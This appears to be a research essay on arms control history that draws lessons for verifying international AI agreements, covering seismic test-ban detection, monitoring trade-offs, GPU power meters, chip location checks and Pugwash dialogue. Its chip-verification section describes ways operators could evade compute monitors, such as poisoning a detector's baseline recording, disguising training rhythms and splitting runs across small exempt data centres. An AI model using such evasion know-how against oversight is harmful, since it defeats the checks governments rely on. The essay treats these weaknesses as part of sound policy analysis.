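The Geneva experts were wrong about the method, too. The first movement of the ground proved a very unreliable way to tell explosions from earthquakes, because background noise often hides it. In the 1960s seismologists found a better test, based on the fact that explosions produce much weaker waves along the earth's surface than earthquakes that send equally strong waves through its interior. By the end of that decade they could monitor underground tests as well as the US government had wanted in 1963. Richards and Zavales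 think the Geneva network would have done about ten times better than that if anyone had built it.

The science of detection was too uncertain to settle the matter, so it would be unfair to conclude that the doubters were simply obstructing a treaty. When the United States exploded a bomb 350 metres down in New Mexico in December 1961, analysts working from the seismic signals placed it about 130 kilometres deep, where it could only have been an earthquake. Scoville noticed that Soviet delegates tended to make detection sound easy while Western delegates stressed the difficulties, as each government's policy required. Even with a perfect estimate of how many tests would escape detection, Kennedy would still have had to decide how many to accept.

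### Monitoring that reveals too much

Soviet leaders said they feared that inspectors would spy. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this kind of fear is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring must reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but not so much that it helps a rival attack or outbuild that country. If no level of monitoring meets both requirements, the two sides cannot make a deal.

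A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how the first requirement works. Suppose a secret attempt to build a weapon costs a country 1 and has a 10% chance of success. Success is worth 50, so the expected gain is 4. The treaty is worth 20 to the country, and it ends if the attempt succeeds or if the rival detects a failed one. Without monitoring, the expected loss from ending the treaty is only 2, so the country gains by cheating. If the rival has about an 11% chance of detecting a failed attempt, the expected loss rises to about 4, which cancels the gain. Monitoring can therefore deter cheating even when it is far from perfect, if both sides value the treaty.

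The second requirement sets an upper limit on access. Each increase in access may also reveal to the rival where the weapons are and how well the country guards them. At some point the rival would gain more by using that knowledge than by keeping the treaty.

In the 1990s American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was mainly protecting himself, because the office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft or armies. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how weak its defences were.

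The two sides can sometimes relax the trade-off by measuring less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower checks. Fujimoto and Benz describe a neutron detector that let inspectors distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside, without revealing how the missile worked.

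The 1963 treaty fits the theory well, since it banned only the tests that each side could detect from outside. The theory explains the failure to ban underground tests less well. Khrushchev had offered two or three inspections, so he evidently thought some access was safe, and it is hard to believe that going from three to eight would have made inspections intolerable. Coe and Vaynman reply to such objections that domestic opponents have influence only because safe monitoring is too weak to satisfy them. But in 1963 some opponents wanted to keep testing even if a ban could be verified.

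### Technologies with civilian uses

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines which technologies make this trade-off worse. It classifies 24 technologies by how easily an observer can distinguish their military uses from their civilian ones, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes many other secrets when the technology is widely used.

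| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements are easiest | Warships and aircraft: agreements rely on watching from a distance |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Plants that make fissile material: agreements need intrusive inspections, which governments can often accept | Drones, cyber weapons and satellites after 1970: agreements almost always fail |

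Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner of their chart the "dead zone". The only arms control agreement they find there is the treaty banning biological weapons, which has serious verification problems.

Limits on a technology can become easier or harder to verify over time. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States demanded inspections of both and got no agreement. Later the Soviet Union put its missiles in underground silos and built larger rockets for space, and the two governments could then limit missiles without inspectors. With satellites, verification became harder. More people came to depend on them, and it also became harder to tell a repair craft from a weapon.

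AI seems to belong in the dead zone. The same model and the same chips can serve both an army and an insurance company. Verifying an AI agreement would require checking something narrower than "military AI", much as the neutron detector checked one feature of a missile.

### Checking the chips

Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) made an early case for learning from nuclear inspectors. Nuclear and AI treaties would both have to restrict companies as well as governments, protect secrets and track items with civilian uses across whole countries. Baker thought the problems of verifying an AI treaty could become as manageable as those of nuclear verification if researchers first developed ways to check AI hardware without exposing what its owners were doing. The main difference he saw was political, in that governments cared less about AI risks and so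 would be less willing to accept burdensome verification.

Chips are attractive to inspectors because they are physical objects that use a lot of power. But Fujimoto and Benz object that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that experts can check independently, while nobody has an equivalent for detecting harmful AI behaviour in advance. Measuring chips answers only part of this objection, because inspectors may be able to tell from a meter that a data centre is training a model, but not what the model will be able to do. A treaty would therefore have to limit the amount of training instead of limiting the danger directly.

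Researchers have begun to test such meters. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip. Kimpson fitted a detection program only to readings from permitted activity, such as answering requests or idling, with no examples of training. The program detected all 188 short episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

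This is a good result for a method that does not need to know in advance how someone might cheat. But Kimpson used one chip and a small model, and did not test the method against an operator who adapts to it. The method also depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. An operator who secretly trains a model during that recording can cause the program to classify training as permitted, and the program may then miss it without any sign of a fault.

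False alarms could be a problem at scale. At one every 8.8 hours per chip, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 a day. However, that rate is estimated from a single alarm. Inspectors could also ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run would involve many chips at once.

A meter outside the building would be less intrusive. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the data centre's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that identifies training by this rhythm. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false alarm rate. The most effective of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of observation still detected at least 87%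 of the disguised runs.

In small experiments, training a model to the same standard with the disguise also took about two to four times as much compute. A meter, unlike a seismograph, might therefore discourage cheating even when it fails to detect it.

These figures come from simulated power data, not from a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the meter. Kimpson and colleagues allowed one false alarm per 1,000 day-long observations. Monitoring 1,000 data centres every day would therefore produce about 365 false alarms a year, more than the 20 to 100 unidentified tremors that the Geneva experts expected. But an inspector can visit a known building much more easily than a drilling crew can search 40 square miles.

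Another method would estimate a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that a bill requiring location checks on exported AI chips passed the US House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. The bill is meant to stop smuggling, and location checks would not show what a chip is computing.

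A developer could save copies of a model at intervals during training so that inspectors could repeat parts of the run and confirm that the records are genuine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this method and a proposed security processor that would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof case and record how much computing the chip does. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that such processors would mainly come with new chips, while older chips would run for years with few or no guarantees.

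Each side would also have to trust the equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by monitoring the connection between a data centre and the outside world instead of the chips inside. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off also applies, because a complete register of large data centres would help inspectors but give a rival a list of targets for the sabotage that MAIM relies on.

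### Chips that nobody declares

All these methods require inspectors to know where the chips are. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and found that most concentrate on monitoring known sites, although enforcement would fail first at hidden ones. They cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but had identified the data centres holding only 15% of the total. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments could do better. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones.

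Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about known sites, because inspectors who cannot tell what a data centre is doing can have it switched off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, includes such a rule. The rule would work, but an inconclusive inspection would be very expensive for every business that depends on the data centre's chips. A government would be reluctant to sign a treaty that could shut down its hospitals' software because of an unclear meter reading.

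Small sites are a harder problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests exempting data centres that are too small for a large training run, but warns that developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. A group of exempt data centres could then jointly carry out a training run that the treaty forbids.

In the earlier illustration, the odds of detection rose with the number of secret tests. A country might need only one secret training run to get the model it wanted, as in the 7% case, but a large run can last for months. That would give a meter at a known site many chances to detect it, though an unknown site would have no meter. The useful size of a nuclear explosion also stayed roughly the same while seismologists' instruments improved, whereas AI inspectors would have to detect smaller and smaller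 runs as developers learn to do more with less compute.

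## Epistemic community: did the experts change policy?

The scientists who argued over seismographs gave Eisenhower and Kennedy much of what they knew about a test ban. It is harder to show that either president did anything differently as a result. Political scientists often approach this problem through the idea of an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share four things. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of the journal issue that carried Adler's article, lists them:

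- values that give the members a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes a problem, and so about which policies would help
- tests of validity, or agreed ways of judging whether a claim in their field is sound
- a policy aim to which they apply their expertise

Haas uses the first two to separate epistemic communities from other groups.

| | Shared beliefs about cause and effect | No shared beliefs about cause and effect |
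|---|---|---|
| **Shared values** | Epistemic communities | Lobbies and social movements |
| **No shared values** | Professions and academic disciplines | Legislatures and government agencies |

Economists as a whole are a profession rather than an epistemic community, since they share methods but want different things. Keynesian economists can form an epistemic community because they also agree on what governments should do. Haas adds that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if events undermined their beliefs about cause and effect, whereas a lobby would carry on.

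The American arms controllers fit this definition only loosely. Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* describes them as several factions that found common ground against their rivals. Many of the scientists would have preferred disarmament and supported arms control as a temporary measure, while the RAND strategists had come to arms control by studying bomber bases. Adler also describes a competing school that thought a country could fight and win a nuclear war.

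Some experts also changed sides. Maurer writes in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that Brennan, who edited the 1960 *Daedalus* issue, later argued for using arms control to limit Soviet military advantage. In 1969 Wohlstetter defended President Nixon's missile defence system while Wiesner attacked it.

The strategists fit the definition of an epistemic community least well on tests of validity. A physicist can check whether a radar can distinguish a warhead from a decoy, but nobody could check whether exposed bombers make leaders more likely to attack without watching several nuclear crises end in war. Adler concedes that nuclear strategy could not be tested, and puts "scientific" in quotation marks when he describes the strategists' theories. He thinks the lack of tests increased their influence, because leaders who had never seen a nuclear war had only models to rely on.

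That is plausible, but the competing school's models were just as untested, so evidence of the arms controllers' influence does not show that they were right. Haas's test of good faith also does not work here, because only a war could have forced a strategist to withdraw.

### How an idea becomes policy

Adler's account is evolutionary, and he took part of it from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who had described how scientific concepts change. It has five parts:

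1. Variation: after 1945 people proposed many incompatible ways of dealing with the bomb, from world government to preparing for a nuclear war that could be won.
2. Innovation: between about 1958 and 1960, physicists and strategists combined some of these ideas into a theory of arms control.
3. Selection: politicians choose among the ideas on offer, for political reasons as well as on merit.
4. Diffusion: the chosen ideas spread through books, hearings, conferences and negotiations, at home and then abroad. The book version of the *Daedalus* issue sold out its first printing of 20,000 copies, which was unheard of for so specialised a work.
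5. Lasting change in behaviour: governments build the ideas into treaties and routines that outlive the people who first adopted them.

Adler's main example of lasting change is the ABM Treaty.

Selection makes this account realistic, since presidents don't simply do what experts tell them. It also makes the account hard to refute. If a president adopts an idea to win an election, Adler can count the election as part of the selection. Evidence that the president would have done the same thing without the idea would damage the account much more.

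### From Sputnik to the hotline

Eisenhower created the President's Science Advisory Committee within two months of Sputnik's launch in October 1957. Adler lists its 18 original members, who included Bethe, Wiesner and Killian. Until then Eisenhower had heard about nuclear testing mainly from Teller and his allies, who wanted it to continue. The new committee supported a test ban in April 1958, and Eisenhower proposed the technical talks in Geneva the same month. In August his science adviser gained a seat on the Committee of Principals, a new group that settled arms control policy. The other members were the secretaries of state and defence and the heads of the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission.

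The scientists had a receptive president. Eisenhower had said of nuclear war that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets", but he had not been drawn to a test ban in particular. *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Knopf 2018), which sums up Knopf's earlier research on protest, finds that American and foreign protests against fallout forced the administration to make the testing issue a priority. The committee had a narrower role, giving Eisenhower a technical case for doing what the protesters wanted and respectable physicists to set against Teller.

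Under Kennedy, experts who had advised officials became officials themselves. Wiesner became the president's science adviser and McGeorge Bundy his national security adviser. Robert McNamara, the new Secretary of Defense, brought in several RAND analysts, including Charles Hitch, Henry Rowen and Alain Enthoven. Schelling turned down a Pentagon post on arms control, recommended John McNaughton, a Harvard law professor, and offered to teach him the subject. In September 1961 Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which gave arms control a permanent staff. Haas regards this kind of foothold in the bureaucracy as the usual way an epistemic community makes its influence last.

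However, the same administration carried out one of the largest missile build-ups of the Cold War. White House staff thought about 450 Minuteman missiles would be enough. McNamara asked for roughly twice as many, reportedly because he believed Congress would accept no fewer, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000. Officials who knew Schelling's argument about retaliatory forces still built more missiles than it implied they needed.

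The hotline between Washington and Moscow is the easiest idea to trace from a strategist's proposal to a signed agreement. Schelling was among the first to suggest it, and he pressed for it again in 1961 while leading a government study of war by accident and miscalculation. Others had the same idea independently. Jess Gorkin, the editor of the Sunday magazine *Parade*, began a public campaign for a hotline in March 1960, and Gerard Smith, who ran the State Department's planning staff, promoted one inside the government.

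The United States included better communications in the disarmament proposals it presented in April 1962, and a Soviet draft that July accepted the principle. During the Cuban missile crisis that October, one of Khrushchev's letters took nearly twelve hours to reach Kennedy in readable form, while each government was trying to guess what the other would do next. The two governments signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963, and the link, a pair of teleprinter circuits, opened that August.

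The Cuban crisis is the obvious rival explanation for the hotline, and it explains the speed of the agreement but not the earlier proposals. After the crisis, the two governments separated the idea from the unworkable disarmament plans they had left it in and agreed on it within months. This fits Haas's view that a shock often sends officials looking for advice. But if Schelling had never mentioned the idea, Gorkin or Smith would probably have put it in front of the same people. The hotline is therefore good evidence that expert ideas reached officials, but not that any particular expert was necessary.

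### The American fight over missile defence

The ABM Treaty is harder for sceptics of expert influence to explain, because it restricted a weapon that sounds purely protective. Soldiers and voters had good reason to want a defence against missiles, and it took an argument to persuade anyone that a country might be safer without one.

The argument had a technical part and a strategic part. The technical part was that an attacker could cheaply overwhelm interceptors with decoys. A light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path through space, where there is no air to slow the balloon. Suppose a country fires 100 warheads, and the defender has 100 interceptors that each destroy their target 80% of the time. Without decoys, 20 warheads get through. If the attacker adds 900 balloons that the radar cannot tell from warheads, only about 10 interceptors will go after real warheads. They destroy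 8, and 92 get through.

The strategic argument was that a missile defence gives a rival reason to build more missiles. The physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race to a Pugwash conference in India in January 1964. That October, Wiesner and Herbert York, a former head of Pentagon research, made the case to the public in *Scientific American*. Adler records that Nitze called their article "outrageous, an incitement, an example of dirty pool". In November, the Soviet Union paraded what looked like an interceptor missile through Moscow.

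McNamara came to share the scientists' view. In January 1967 President Johnson gathered the current and former White House science advisers and Pentagon research directors to ask whether a defence against a Soviet attack would work and whether he should build one. They advised against it. Johnson also had other reasons for wanting a deal with Moscow. According to Maurer, he was paying for both the Vietnam War and his social programmes, and he feared that conservatives would punish him if the United States alone held back from building a defence. A treaty would save money and protect him from their criticism, but Moscow was not yet interested.

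In September 1967 McNamara gave a speech in San Francisco explaining how missile defences feed an arms race, and at the end he announced that the United States would build a missile defence system called Sentinel. It would have 17 sites and protect the country against the small missile force that China was expected to have. This odd compromise satisfied few of the scientists or generals. Suburban residents near the planned sites then protested, and opponents in Congress now had physicists ready to testify.

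Nixon took office in 1969 with a different view. He had promised conservative voters some form of missile defence. His Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, and Laird's deputy, David Packard, thought American electronics and computing would eventually produce a much better system than the Soviet Union could build. In March Laird proposed Safeguard, which would use Sentinel's components at a dozen sites, mainly to defend missile silos.

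This complicated the argument about stability, because protecting silos preserves the ability to launch a second strike. Wohlstetter could therefore support Safeguard on the principles he had helped to establish in the 1950s. Opponents replied that an attacker could blind the system by destroying a few large radars, and that Moscow could not rule out the United States later extending it to cities. Herman Kahn complained that about 90% of the scientists who spoke publicly on defence matters opposed missile defence. In August the Senate split 50-50 on funding the first phase, and Vice-President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in favour.

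Two groups inside the administration then came to support limits on defences, for different reasons. Smith, by now the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and Secretary of State William Rogers wanted tight limits because they thought defences were destabilising. Laird and Packard still wanted defences, but they concluded that Congress would pay for only two sites, so they began to favour a treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the same number. In April 1970 the United States proposed limiting each side to one or two sites, and the Soviet delegation accepted the principle immediately.

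Laird and Packard soon regretted it. That summer a Senate debate suggested that Congress might pay for more sites if they defended only missile fields. In 1971 the Pentagon demanded four American sites for one Soviet site, and the American negotiators later fell back to two for one. The Pentagon then wanted to place short-range interceptors beside every missile silo, thousands in all, while the Soviet Union kept only its system around Moscow. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, decided that the Soviets would accept only equality. The treaty of May 1972 allowed each side two sites.

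### The argument, premise by premise

The claim that experts caused these agreements has three premises:

1. The ideas came before the policies.
2. Officials adopted the ideas, and did not merely reach similar conclusions.
3. Without the experts, the policies would have been different.

The first premise holds up well. The strategist Colin Gray, whom Adler cites, called modern arms control theory an invention of the strategic studies community between 1958 and 1960, several years before any of the treaties. The case against missile defence was in print more than two years before Johnson proposed talks. But some of the thinking happened inside government. Ruina ran the Pentagon's advanced research agency from 1961 to 1963 and oversaw work on missile defence there, so he was hardly an outsider bringing a new idea to officials.

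The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Smith and Rogers argued inside the Nixon administration that missile defences would upset the strategic balance, in terms taken directly from the theory of stability. In 1968 Halperin, Schelling's co-author, had helped prepare the Pentagon's position for the talks. Schelling told Congress in 1969 that thinking about nuclear weapons had changed over the decade "partly because technological progress obliges us to" and partly because of years of writing, hearings and negotiation. He claimed that the vulnerability of retaliatory forces had become the main criterion for designing an agreement with Moscow.

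But President Nixon and his closest adviser, Henry Kissinger, mainly wanted a deal that would support détente, their policy of relaxing tensions with Moscow, and they wanted it before the 1972 election. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter from a biography of Paul Nitze, even says that the details did not matter to them. Kissinger knew the theory, since he had contributed to the *Daedalus* issue. In a memo of May 1969, quoted by Maurer, he told Nixon that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". He wanted both stability and advantage, and belonging to the Cambridge circle had not determined which he would put first.

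Haas also warns that officials sometimes consult experts to justify a policy they already want, or to have someone to blame if it fails. Frequent use of the experts' language in official records is therefore weak evidence that officials adopted their ideas. Better evidence would be an official accepting an unwelcome conclusion because of the experts' argument. McNamara is the closest example, since he opposed a weapon that the Joint Chiefs wanted and that his own department had spent years developing.

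### Would policy have been different?

The third premise is the most important and the hardest to test. Haas recommends identifying the outcomes the experts ruled out, considering other explanations, and comparing cases where an expert community was active with cases where it was not.

Nuclear parity is one such explanation. Around 1969 the Soviet Union caught up with the United States in land-based intercontinental missiles. Each country could now destroy the other whatever the other did, so perhaps both would have wanted limits even without a theory of arms control. The political scientist Steve Weber, whom Adler discusses, argues that this shared power made the two countries joint custodians of the international system.

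Parity helps explain why Moscow rejected talks in early 1967 and accepted them later, but it explains the content of the agreements less well. The treaty on defences was permanent and set the tightest limits, while the agreement on offensive missiles was meant to last only five years and let both sides add warheads. Two countries that simply wanted to freeze an equal balance would have had no obvious reason to restrict defences so much more severely.

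Knopf distinguishes learning what nuclear weapons do from learning what to do about them. People who agreed on how destructive the weapons are have variously concluded that governments should abolish them, seek stability or seek superiority. Someone therefore had to argue for stability, and in the United States it was mostly these scientists and strategists who did.

Public protest is a stronger rival explanation. Knopf, whose 1998 book includes a case study of the movement against missile defence, concludes that protest can put arms control on the agenda and help a finished treaty through the Senate, but has little effect on the details that governments negotiate. That would leave the experts to shape the content. In the case of missile defence, though, protest had some effect on the content too, because the number of sites in the American proposal depended on what Congress would fund, and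 protest had helped to turn Congress against it.

The sequence of events in 1969 helps to separate the physicists' influence from that of suburban residents. In March, Nixon responded to the residents' objection by moving the system away from most cities, but half the Senate still voted against it in August. By then opponents needed reasons that applied to a site in Montana as well as one outside Boston, and the physicists had supplied them. If residents' fears had been the only cause of the opposition, moving the sites should have done more to end it. This inference is not conclusive, because senators were also angry about Vietnam and military spending in general.

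Historians who emphasise competition offer the most serious challenge. Maurer's *Competitive arms control* (2022) draws on newly opened archives to argue that a central American aim in the talks was to steer the nuclear rivalry towards areas where the United States was stronger. Brendan Rittenhouse Green's *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), which Cameron (2025) cites alongside Maurer's work, makes a similar case about the Cold War more broadly. Green argues that American leaders never trusted mutual vulnerability to keep them safe and used arms control to help them compete.

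The records of Laird and Packard's manoeuvres undermine any simple version of Adler's story. Adler describes expert ideas that became shared expectations and then a treaty, but two of the men who made the treaty possible rejected the central idea and spent 1971 trying to escape its consequences. Maurer calls the result a creative misunderstanding. He sees the treaty as a compromise that advocates of stability and advocates of advantage each needed for their own reasons, not as an outright victory for the competitive school.

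That account also gives the experts a larger role than it first appears to. Laird and Packard accepted tight limits only because they had given up on Congress. Scientists had helped to create the opposition in Congress, so they influenced Laird and Packard without persuading them. Adler's theory allows for this, because politicians can select an idea without believing the reasons behind it. But Laird and Packard's reasons weaken his claim about shared understanding, at least on the American side.

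The competitive explanation also accounts better for what the treaty permitted. Smith and others wanted to ban missile defences altogether, partly because a complete ban would have been easier to verify. The Pentagon insisted on keeping at least one site and the right to test, so that the United States could build more later. The negotiators therefore had to define which radars and test launches counted as part of a missile defence. They needed experts for that work, although the experts had argued against the decision they were carrying out.

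### The cases the experts lost

The failures are a useful check on what the experts contributed, because other factors might explain the successes.

| Date | What leading experts wanted | Position of those with power to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1944–45 | An early approach to Moscow, and a demonstration of the bomb | Churchill refused the first, and US officials rejected the second | Neither happened |
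| 1952 | A postponement of the first hydrogen bomb test | The National Security Council saw no reason to wait | The test went ahead |
| 1963 | A ban on all nuclear tests | Kennedy wanted one, but the military chiefs and many senators did not | Underground tests continued |
| 1963 | A direct link to Moscow | Both leaders wanted one after Cuba | Agreement within months |
| 1967 | No missile defence | McNamara agreed, but the Joint Chiefs and leading members of Congress did not | Johnson approved Sentinel |
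| 1969–70 | A halt to missiles with several warheads | The Senate urged a pause, but the Pentagon wanted the missiles | Deployment began in 1970 |
| 1972 | Strict limits on missile defence | Half the Senate opposed the system, and Nixon wanted a deal | The ABM Treaty |

The rows for 1969–70 and 1972 are the best comparison, because the experts, the president and the theory were nearly the same in both. According to the theory of stability, a missile with several warheads was at least as dangerous as a missile defence. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both countries to suspend deployment of these missiles. But the resolution was not binding, no suburban residents had to live near the new warheads, and the Pentagon valued a technology in which the United States was ahead. The administration deployed the missiles that June. Kissinger later said he wished he had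 thought harder about the consequences.

According to *The Nixon Administration, the MIRV-Mistake, and the SALT Negotiations*, the 1972 agreement on offensive missiles spurred the arms race and led to a large build-up because it limited launchers but not the warheads on them. Critics of the ABM Treaty blame the theory behind it. NIPP (2021), a National Institute for Public Policy publication, reports that supporters told the Senate that American restraint on defences would stop further Soviet missile deployments. It cites the Soviet general Nikolai Detinov, who said the treaty instead freed resources for new missiles with multiple warheads.

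This is a fair criticism of the promises made to the Senate but a weaker test of the theory, because the United States was adding warheads to its own missiles throughout, and nobody can say how many each side would have built against large defences. It does show that experts can get a policy adopted and still be wrong about its effects.

In every successful case in the table, people with the power to decide or to block a decision wanted the same result as the experts, often for reasons of their own. In *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*, Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis argue that only the people who make the decisions can "reliably" affect them. They base this on the earliest failures, in which Szilard and Bohr had prestige, expertise, good arguments and access to the most powerful men in the world, but neither got what he wanted. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, a review of their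 work, accepts only the weaker lesson that people who want influence need a good understanding of the institutions they hope to influence.

Langosco's caution seems right. Burja and Lerangis studied one wartime episode, when secrecy kept the scientists from finding allies in Congress or among the public. The two scientists were also acting almost alone and asking for quick decisions. Adler's experts had more than a decade, a shared vocabulary, journals, students, and colleagues in government. Adler even counts Szilard among the most important sources of arms control ideas, because Szilard anticipated the nuclear stalemate and was one of the first people to oppose missile defence. Szilard failed completely if judged by what Truman did in 1945, but by 1972 governments had adopted at least one policy that he had been early to recommend.

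Adler's evidence still supports part of the harsher view. The arms controllers did best after some of them took official posts, and even then a president could overrule them. But "reliably" is a standard that decision-makers do not meet either. McNamara had to announce a missile defence he had argued against, even though he ran the Pentagon. Johnson approved it although he would have preferred a treaty. Nixon wanted a dozen sites, but Congress would not pay for them.

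## Unofficial talks between scientists of rival states

The quarrels in Washington explain why the United States came to want limits on missile defence, but not why the Soviet Union agreed to them. The Soviet Union had started building defences first, and its leaders had regarded them as harmless. One theory is that Soviet scientists learned the case for limits from Americans they met at unofficial conferences and then took it to their own government.

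Participants in unofficial dialogue, known as Track II, have access to their governments but do not represent them. Unlike negotiators, they can try out an idea without anyone treating it as an offer. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, Rani's case study of the 1972 treaty, also distinguishes Track II from "Track 1.5", in which officials take part unofficially.

Propaganda is hard to separate from dialogue. In the 1950s the Soviet government supported peace conferences to promote its foreign policy, and it hoped to use Pugwash the same way. A fair test of dialogue is whether participants ever change their minds and argue for their new view at home.

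### How Pugwash worked

The Pugwash conferences grew out of a manifesto against the arms race, signed by Albert Einstein and other scientists, which the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out in London in July 1955. Twenty-two scientists, four of them Soviet, attended the first conference two years later, and the businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for it. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, describe how a small Continuing Committee then ran the organisation. The committee chose the places and topics, and nobody could attend without its invitation. It later kept its distance from Eaton, and the national groups each paid it an agreed sum every year.

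A conference usually lasted three to five days. Participants read one another's papers beforehand and could not attribute remarks afterwards. The committee set aside small rooms for private conversations and arranged picnics and concerts where people could talk more freely. A newsletter, Pugwash (1965), printed a working group's report and abstracts of most of the papers from that year's conference in Venice, but the committee hoped that participants would pass on the more sensitive conclusions quietly to people they knew in government.

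Soviet participants were much better placed to reach their government than some of the Western organisers were. Joseph Rotblat, the British-based physicist who was secretary general from 1959, and Eugene Rabinowitch were outsiders in London and Washington and often relied on better-connected colleagues. The Soviet committee members Aleksandr Topchiev and Dmitrii Skobeltsyn belonged to the political elite and had direct links to the Kremlin.

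The same links meant that the Soviet participants were not free to act independently. Evangelista's *The paradox of state strength* (1995) cites Communist Party files in which the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences proposed in January 1960 that a delegation be sent to a Pugwash meeting. The party's Secretariat dealt with the matter the next month. American readers of conference reports knew about this problem. A memorandum in the Meselson Archive reports a remark by the Soviet general Nikolai Talensky but includes a warning that he might have intended it for the officials who would read the memorandum.

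### Doty's smaller group

It was hard to change anyone's mind at a large conference, so from 1964 some of the participants also met in a smaller group whose proceedings were confidential. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist who had served on the President's Science Advisory Committee, led the Americans, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, an engineer and vice-president of the Soviet Academy, led the Soviets. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences supported the group and organised the American participation.

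The group called itself the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, although much of what it discussed was arms control. The word "disarmament" avoided a problem with translating "arms control" into Russian. The Russian word *kontrol* usually means checking or inspection rather than power over something, so a literal translation suggested that foreigners would inspect Soviet weapons and leave them in place. Soviet officials had suspected the West of wanting exactly that at Geneva in 1958.

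The best-documented meeting took place in Moscow from 28 to 30 December 1967. The Americans prepared for it in close contact with their government. The National Security Archive's *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967) records that members of the American group met officials from the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency on 5 December. Almost all the group's members thought the most useful result would be to bring the Soviet government to official talks. On 7 December, Doty (1967) sent Millionshchikov an article and some questions so that the Soviet participants could prepare. A note from the National Security Council (1967) called Millionshchikov's willingness to meet "a sign of interest" but added that it could be a "fishing expedition" before official talks.

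The seven Americans included Wiesner, Ruina and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and White House consultant. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* lists among the Soviet participants Millionshchikov, the leading physicist Lev Artsimovich, and Aleksandr Shchukin, a radio engineer and general who was deputy chief of the commission that oversaw the Soviet arms industry. Several observers sat at the back without speaking, among them a colonel general from the General Staff and a KGB colonel. By a strict definition this was no longer a meeting of private citizens, but the observers' presence meant that the arguments reached the Soviet military and security service whether or not the scientists repeated them.

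The Americans assumed someone was recording them. In Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025), the physicist Richard Garwin remembers sessions at which all the Russians left the room. Yevgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist active in later talks, assured the Americans that "no word would be missed". Once Kissinger was running Nixon's foreign policy, Garwin would talk to him in his office before leaving for Moscow.

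### An idea crosses to Moscow

In January 1964, Ruina and Gell-Mann presented a paper against missile defence to the Pugwash conference in India. Some of the Soviet scientists at first thought the proposal was a translation error, because nobody expected a country to be asked to leave itself undefended. Gell-Mann writes in *Meeting Millionshchikov* that he, Ruina and Carl Kaysen, a former White House official, first showed the paper privately to the Soviet delegation. Millionshchikov, one of the delegates, understood the proposal but rejected it at breakfast the next day. He recalled Niels Bohr's remark that a theory had to be crazy to be correct, and called theirs "completely crazy". He said that people stopped him in the street in Moscow to ask for protection from American missiles, and that a Soviet government that refused to defend them would not get a single vote at the next election.

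That summer Gell-Mann attended a physics conference at Dubna, near Moscow. He recalls in *Millionshchikov's message to me* that Millionshchikov, who had no part in the conference, crossed the cafeteria to find him, reminded him of the paper, said, "Well, it's not so crazy," and then left for Moscow. Rani reports that two American scientists who knew Millionshchikov before and after he changed his mind attributed the change to informal meetings with Americans in between. Sources differ on how sceptical he had been.

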